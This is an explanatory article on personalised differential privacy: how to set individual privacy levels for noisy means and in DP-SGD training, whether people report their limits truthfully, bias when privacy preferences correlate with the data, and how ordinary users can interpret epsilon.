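Cummings and colleagues mistakenly wrote the sum of the first $t+1$ limits in place of $T$ in both the published paper and their September 2022 preprint. In the two-group example with $t=50$, the correct range runs from 5 to 505 and contains the best value, 90, whereas the printed range runs from 500.1 to 1000.1 and excludes it. The printed range's lower end gives a variance of 0.00491, and its upper end would give the relaxed group an $\varepsilon$ of almost 20, twice their limit.

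Cummings and colleagues state that their search takes $O(n)$ time, which grows in proportion to the number of people, $n$. Chaudhuri and colleagues object that the search evaluates a function at about $n$ values of $t$, and that each evaluation takes time proportional to $n$. The total is therefore $O(n^2)$. Sorting the limits takes a further $O(n\log n)$.

Their own algorithm takes $O(n\log n)$ in total because it finds the pooled group without trying every size. It goes through the people from the strictest to the most relaxed and gives each one the smaller of their limit and

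$$\frac{\sum\varepsilon_j^2+8}{\sum\varepsilon_j},$$

where the sums run over the people it has already dealt with. Once one person's limit exceeds this number, everybody after them gets the same $\varepsilon$. In the two-group example, the number is 1.7 when the algorithm reaches the first relaxed person, and it stays at 1.7 for the other 49. The 8 is $2/\sigma^2$ at $\sigma^2=1/4$, the largest variance possible for data in a range of length 1, so the platform doesn't need to know the true variance. The original search could be just as fast if the platform kept running totals of the limits and their squares, since each evaluation would then take a fixed amount of time.

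### Whether another kind of estimator could do better

Cummings and colleagues find the best noisy weighted average, which leaves open whether some entirely different method would be more accurate. Chaudhuri and colleagues address this with a lower bound that applies to every method that respects the limits. Let $T_k$ be the sum of the $k$ strictest limits. For every $k$, the error under the least favourable distribution is at least

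$$\frac{1}{512}\min\left(\frac{1}{T_k^2+n-k},\ \frac14\right).$$

The proof compares two distributions with slightly different means. Differential privacy restricts how much the data of the $k$ strictest people can change the output, and the other $n-k$ people supply only limited statistical evidence, even without privacy. If the two means are close enough, the outputs look nearly the same under both distributions, so no method can reliably identify the correct mean.

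Chaudhuri and colleagues then prove that the error of the capped estimator is always within a constant factor of this bound, so no other method can have an advantage that keeps growing as more people join. Their version publishes the midpoint of the data range whenever the noisy average would be less accurate, which also deals with the group of ten above. They prove a constant of 226,816, which is far too large to be very informative about any particular data set. They did not try to make it small, and their simulations suggest that a more careful proof could reduce it to about 2,000. In *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, Cyffers and Ziani (2026) still treat as open the question of whether a weighted average is the best choice when people have more than two different limits.

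In the two-group example, the plain average of all 100 data points, with no noise added for privacy, has a variance of 0.0025. The capped estimator's variance is 0.00472, less than twice as large.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 people. When limits ranged from about 0.02 to 7.4, the capped estimator's squared error was about a quarter lower than when each person's $\varepsilon$ equaled their own limit. Giving everyone the strictest person's $\varepsilon$ made the error more than 60 times as large. When limits ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.14, the cap made no difference because it was above everyone's limit.

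### Whether people report their limits truthfully

The platform needs to know each person's privacy limit and can ask them for it. Cummings and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying about their limit, even though the platform pays nothing. In the first case, Fallah and colleagues needed payments to get the same result.

Claim 8 covers people who report a limit below their true one. A lower limit gives the platform fewer designs to choose from, so the variance can only stay the same or rise. Since people care only about accuracy below their true limit, they cannot benefit. Claim 9 covers people who report a limit above their true one. If the platform still gives them an $\varepsilon$ that they accept, the estimate is the same as if they had reported truthfully. If it gives them a larger $\varepsilon$ than they accept, they get the worst possible outcome. Both proofs hold fixed what other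 people report and who joins.

Claim 8 assumes that privacy loss below a person's limit has no cost, which is odd because the model derives the limit from a cost per unit of $\varepsilon$. If one relaxed person in the two-group example falsely claims a limit of 0.1, their $\varepsilon$ drops from 1.7 to 0.1, while the variance rises only from 0.00472 to 0.00480. If they value accuracy as much as people do in the earlier examples, where $f(V)=-40V$, they lose about 0.003 units of benefit. The lie therefore benefits anyone with a privacy cost above about 0.002, and the people in those examples had costs of 50 and 100. If all 50 relaxed people told it, the variance would rise to 0.0225. The same incentive leads people in the model of Bassily and colleagues to add too much noise to their own data.

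The two claims are more convincing when the limit is a rule rather than a preference. For instance, a hospital whose policy sets a maximum $\varepsilon$ for shared records may have no reason to want a lower $\varepsilon$.

Even when people report their limits truthfully, private information can leak because the platform announces $\eta$ and the weights. Anyone who multiplies the two learns the exact limit of every person below the cap. If people with an illness tend to set stricter limits, those limits reveal something about their health that the noise was supposed to hide. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that limits are unrelated to the data and are not themselves private.

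Cyffers and Ziani prove a result, which they credit to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao, that shows how important this assumption is. Suppose the guarantee must hold when a person's data and limit both change, with the stricter of the old and new limits applying. Take two data sets that differ in one person's record, and a third in which that person has the strictest limit in the population, $\varepsilon^*$. The probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon^*}$ between the third data set and each of the others, and so by at most $e^{2\varepsilon^*}$ between the original two. Everyone's $\varepsilon$ is then at most $2\varepsilon^*$, however relaxed their own limit is. In the two-group example, the relaxed group's $\varepsilon$ could be no more than 0.2, and the variance of the best weighted average would be at least 0.0117, about two and a half times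 as high as before.

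## What the results mean for machine-learning data collection

In a footnote, Cummings and colleagues describe estimating the mean as only a possible proxy for harder tasks, such as training a recommendation system, and leave those tasks to future work.

The proxy is reasonable because private training is largely a long series of noisy averages. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, improves a model in many small steps. At each step it draws a random batch of examples, computes how the model's parameters should change to reduce the error on each example (the gradient), and updates the parameters using the average. The private version, DP-SGD, shortens any gradient longer than a "clipping threshold", then adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Clipping limits each person's influence on the sum, just as assuming that the data lie in a range of length 1 limits each person's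 influence on the mean.

The privacy formulas are also similar. As Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, present it, person $i$'s privacy loss over $T$ steps is at most

$$2\alpha T\left(\frac{q_iC_i}{s}\right)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that a batch includes the person's data, $C_i$ is their clipping threshold and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. (This is Rényi differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ is a parameter of that measure.) The product $q_iC_i$ corresponds to the weight $w_i$, and $1/s$ to $\eta$. A platform that trains a model can therefore still protect one person more than another by using their data less.

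Training has a parameter that mean estimation lacks, the number of steps $T$. Each step adds to the privacy loss, so a platform that takes four times as many steps must double the noise at each one to keep the total loss the same. It can also vary the noise from step to step. *When to spend privacy* (2026) studies such schedules and requires the platform either to fix the schedule without looking at the sensitive data or to choose it with a differentially private procedure.

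Cyffers and Ziani point out that more accurate averages don't necessarily produce a better model, because minimising the squared error of the gradient sums doesn't directly guarantee a good training result. They add that nobody has yet characterised the best estimator under personal privacy levels, even for linear regression, and they consider the mean the best proxy for now.

### How much personal levels gain over a single level

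Much of the earlier work on personal privacy levels compares them with giving everyone the strictest person's $\varepsilon$. Cyffers and Ziani argue that this comparison is too easy to win. If one person accepts only 0.01 and everyone else accepts 1, a sensible platform would drop that person's data. They therefore compare the best weighted estimator with the common-level estimator, which picks one $\varepsilon$, drops everyone with a stricter limit and treats the remaining $n_\varepsilon$ people alike. With $\sigma^2$ at its largest possible value of 1/4, its variance is

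$$\frac{1}{4n_\varepsilon}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2n_\varepsilon^2},$$

and the platform chooses the $\varepsilon$ that makes this smallest.

Suppose first that some people have no objection to publishing their data and everyone else has the same limit. The common-level estimator's error is then at most twice that of the best weighted estimator. This is because, if the private data alone give an error of $a$ and the public data alone an error of $b$, the best combination has an error of $ab/(a+b)$, which is at least half the smaller of the two. The ratio between the two estimators' errors gets close to 2 only when the private and public data are about equally informative. It is about 1.95 with 10,000 people at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and just 12 public data points, because the noise makes the 10,000 private data points only about as informative as the 12 public ones.

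With two finite limits, the ratio is at most 4. Cyffers and Ziani give an example where it exceeds 2, with two people whose limits are 1/2 and 1. The common-level estimator has its lowest error, 17/8, when it uses both people's data at level 1/2. The weighted estimator gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3, for an error of 37/36. Neither estimate is useful, though, because publishing the midpoint of the range without collecting any data has an error of at most 1/4.

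With $m$ different limits among $n$ people, the ratio is at most

$$\min\{(1+\log_2 n)^2,\ m^2\}.$$

The weighted estimator's noise depends on the sum of everyone's privacy levels. Some single level always accounts for at least $1/m$ of that sum, so the common-level estimator needs at most $m$ times as much noise and has at most $m^2$ times the variance. Cyffers and Ziani construct a population that comes within a constant factor of this bound. In it, one person accepts $\varepsilon = 1$, two accept 1/2, four accept 1/4, and so on, so every group adds the same amount to the sum and no single level accounts for much of it.

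The table applies both formulas to several populations.

| Population | Best single level | Best weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person at 1/2, 1 at 1 | 2.125 | 1.028 | 2.07 |
| 100 people at 1/2, 100 at 1 | 0.00145 | 0.00142 | 1.02 |
| 50 people at 0.1, 50 at 10 | 0.00501 | 0.00472 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 people at 0.1, 1,000 at 10 | 0.000175 | 0.000161 | 1.09 |
| Ten doubling groups (1,023 people) | 0.501 | 0.025 | 20 |
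| The same, 100 times as large | 0.0000525 | 0.0000119 | 4.4 |

The gain is small in the ordinary two-group cases. In the population of 1,023, personal privacy levels turn a useless estimate into a rough but informative one. Cyffers and Ziani judge the gains to be modest in most practical scenarios, but they base this on hypothetical populations. The gain in practice depends on whether real privacy limits are spread out like those of the doubling groups.

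Cummings et al. argue that the simpler method is more practical because a single $\varepsilon$ is easier to audit, to explain to participants and to adjust when people join or leave. They also say that it gives people with lax limits more privacy than they asked for, but this isn't always true. If 50 people have a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 50 have a limit of 10, the best single level is 10, which gives the relaxed group no extra privacy, whereas the weighted estimator gives them 1.7. The platform could use the relaxed group alone at 1.7, but its error would be 12% higher than the weighted estimator's.

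### Who should choose ε

In the model of Bassily and colleagues, people add noise to their own data, so they need not trust a platform with the true values, but they add too much noise. Suppose three people each have a privacy cost of 1, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and each wants to minimise the variance plus their own $\varepsilon$. If they choose selfishly, each picks $\varepsilon \approx 0.76$ and the variance is 1.48. A designer who minimises the sum of their three objectives picks $\varepsilon \approx 1.10$ for each person, and the variance is 0.88 (the paper prints 0.89).

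This comparison assumes fixed membership. If the three people were free to leave, all of them would, because each has a burden of 2.24 under selfish choice and 1.98 under the designer, but would have a burden of only 1 if they relied on their own data point.

In a group of $k$ people, the selfish $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the designer's by a factor of $k^{1/3}$, so the problem gets worse as groups grow. With 1,000 people, the selfish $\varepsilon$ is a tenth as large and the variance of the noise is 100 times as high. The effect on a large group's accuracy depends on whether each person's privacy loss shrinks as the group grows. If a cryptographic protocol reveals only the sum of the contributions, the loss does shrink, and even selfish members can reach an accurate estimate. If the loss doesn't depend on group size, a designer can still drive the error towards zero by adding people,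 but selfish members can't reduce it below a constant fraction of the error of a single data point.

When one $\varepsilon$ is chosen centrally, the total burden in large groups differs from the social optimum by a constant factor that depends on how much people's privacy costs differ. Where large groups are worthwhile, Bassily and colleagues bound the total burden at $(c_{\max}/c_{\min})^{2/3}$ times the optimum, where $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest privacy costs. If the highest is eight times the lowest, the bound is four times the optimum.

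Keeping people in the group can add very little to the total burden. In another of the paper's examples, four people have a privacy cost of 0.1 and a fifth has a cost of 0.4. The single $\varepsilon$ that minimises the total burden is 1.71, but the fifth person would rather leave at that level. Lowering it to about 1.61 is enough to keep them and raises the total burden by well under 1%.

These results support setting $\varepsilon$ centrally, but they say less in favour of a different $\varepsilon$ for each person.

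### Personal levels in actual training

The most direct extension of the weighted mean is to ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. In *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression*, Acharya, Boenisch and colleagues (2024) weight each person's squared error by $w_i = \varepsilon_i/\sum_j\varepsilon_j$, fit the model, and add noise once to the finished coefficients. Changing one person's data moves the coefficients by at most an amount proportional to $w_i/\lambda$, so each person again has their own privacy guarantee.

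The noise reduces accuracy much more here than in a mean. With $d$ coefficients, its expected squared length is $d(d+1)/\eta^2$, which is the familiar $2/\eta^2$ for $d = 1$ but $930/\eta^2$ for $d = 30$. A larger penalty reduces the noise the method needs but pulls the coefficients towards zero.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on a population in which 34% of people had privacy limits between 0.01 and 0.2, 43% had limits between 0.2 and 1, and 23% had a limit of 1. On a data set of medical costs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared error at $\lambda = 3$ was 0.055, compared with 17.3 when everyone got the strictest person's $\varepsilon$ and 0.0094 with no privacy protection. The method also had up to about 20% lower loss than an older technique that randomly leaves out data from people with strict limits.

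The large gain over 17.3 comes from the weak baseline that Cyffers and Ziani criticise. Among 100 people with these limits, the privacy levels sum to about 52 on average. A single common level of about 0.7, which 38 of them would accept, gives a sum of about 27 and makes the variance of the noise roughly four times as high. Putting everyone at the strictest level makes it hundreds of times as high. Acharya and colleagues did not test the common-level estimator, which would probably have closed most of the gap.

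In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues introduced two versions of individualised DP-SGD for neural networks. SAMPLE includes data from people with strict privacy requirements in batches less often, which lowers $q_i$. SCALE clips their gradients more tightly, which lowers $C_i$. Later work has found one problem with each person's share of the model and another with the privacy guarantee.

Tian and colleagues show that people who set strict privacy limits can end up with a model that works badly for them. If patients with a stigmatised disease set stricter limits than healthy people, their gradients have little influence on training. Where the two groups' gradients point in different directions, a step that improves the model for healthy people can make it worse for the patients. This can happen even if the data set contains equal numbers of both. The platform can't amplify the patients' gradients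 without breaking their privacy limits, and shrinking everyone else's would leave unused some of the privacy the others were willing to give up. Tian and colleagues' algorithm, INO-SGD, instead reduces the weight of selected, less important gradients within each batch, so that training concentrates on the data the model performs poorly on.

This problem doesn't appear in mean estimation because everyone's data come from the same distribution and everyone benefits equally from a lower variance. In the medical case, the people whose data the platform uses least also get the least useful model. A patient who would have joined in the hope of better diagnosis might then have no reason to, even at a very small $\varepsilon$.

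The problem with the guarantee arises in SAMPLE, which keeps the average batch size fixed, as Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*. If many people choose strict limits, the algorithm has to draw everyone else's data more often. It recalibrates the noise so that each person's formal guarantee still holds, but that guarantee is a pair of numbers, $\varepsilon$ and a small failure allowance $\delta$, and two procedures with the same pair can differ in how well they resist an attack. Kaiser and colleagues tested attacks in which either a group of participants or a central party set privacy limits to expose a chosen victim. For 62% of the targeted individuals, the attacks made it easier to tell whether the victim's data were in the training set, without violating anyone's guarantee.

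Other people's choices also affect a person's exposure in the weighted mean, since the cap on $\varepsilon$ depends on the strict group, but any increase appears in that person's $\varepsilon_i$. In SAMPLE, exposure can rise while the stated numbers stay the same. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding an explicit upper limit on this hidden risk to each person's guarantee.

### When privacy preferences depend on the data

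The disease example breaks another assumption, that people's privacy preferences have nothing to do with their data. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, work out the resulting bias. If each person's data $d$ count in proportion to some amount $a$, then as the number of people grows, the estimate approaches

$$\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d,a)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}.$$

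The second term is zero only if the data and the weights are uncorrelated, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

In the group with 50 people at 0.1 and 50 at 10, suppose the strict people's data average 0.6 and the relaxed people's average 0.4, so the true mean is 0.5. The weighted estimator gives the relaxed people 94% of the weight, so its estimate averages 0.41. Its squared bias is 0.008, which is larger than the total variance of 0.0047 that the platform minimised. The common-level estimator drops the strict people and averages 0.40.

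With 1,000 people in each group, the best single level becomes 0.1, which includes everybody equally and has no bias. The weighted estimator still gives more weight to the relaxed group and averages 0.47. Its variance is only 0.000014 lower than the single level's, while its squared bias is about 0.0008. A platform that suspects even a modest correlation would do better with the single level here.

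Correlation also makes people's limits sensitive, and the usual definition of personal privacy does not protect them. Chaudhuri and Courtade observe that a program that publishes everyone's limits satisfies the definition, because it does not use the data.

They propose comparing the data set with and without the person, including their limit, and requiring that the probability of any output change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ for that person's own $\varepsilon$. Swapping a strict person for a relaxed one then counts as a removal and an addition, so the two limits add up. This avoids capping everyone's $\varepsilon$ at twice the strictest limit. However, an attacker who already knows how many people took part, and that the last one is either a strict person with one value or a relaxed person with another, may be able to tell which.

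The method estimates a mean under the new definition by dividing a noisy weighted sum by a noisy weighted count, and it splits each person's $\varepsilon$ between the two. Each weight depends only on that person's own record, so the platform doesn't need to know how preferences and data are related. The estimate is still biased. In one example from the paper, ten people hold a 0 and demand complete privacy, ten hold a 1 and accept $\varepsilon = 1$, and ten hold a 2 and demand no privacy. The true mean is 1, but the published estimate averages about 1.6. Some bias is unavoidable when the correlation is unknown, because the output can't depend at all on people who demand complete privacy.

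An earlier paper by Chaudhuri and Courtade, *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024), gives accuracy guarantees for estimating means and frequencies when people's data and privacy demands are correlated, but it treats those demands as public. Little is known about how strong such correlations are in practice. For their 2025 experiments, Chaudhuri and Courtade found no public data set that records both people's data and their privacy demands, so they asked GPT-4o to invent body weights and privacy demands. The correlation in the invented data was −0.84, but this is weak evidence about real people.

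### Whether people can act on ε

All of these designs need people to state a privacy cost or a limit, or at least to judge an $\varepsilon$ that the platform offers. Bassily and colleagues cite two studies that Cummings co-authored, one led by Nanayakkara (2023) and one by Dekel (2022), as evidence that people can understand and quantify their privacy preferences and trade privacy against the benefits of sharing data. That supports the model's basic premise, but the formulas take exact numbers as inputs, which is a stronger requirement.

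The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how well an attacker can guess whether a person's record is in the data set. Suppose the attacker knows everything else and would otherwise have to guess at random. Under the definition of Chaudhuri and Courtade, the attacker can guarantee at most a $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$ probability of guessing right, whether or not the record is there.

| ε | Attacker's best chance |
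|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 1.7 | 85% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Someone who sets a limit of 10 has asked for almost no protection, though the number alone does not make this obvious. The attacker's chance of success also does not rise in proportion to the limit. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 1 adds about 21 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 10 adds 5. Under a linear privacy cost, however, the second increase is almost eight times as bad as the first.

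A participant would need to know more than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to make this calculation for a model trained with SAMPLE, because the risk also depends on everyone else's choices.
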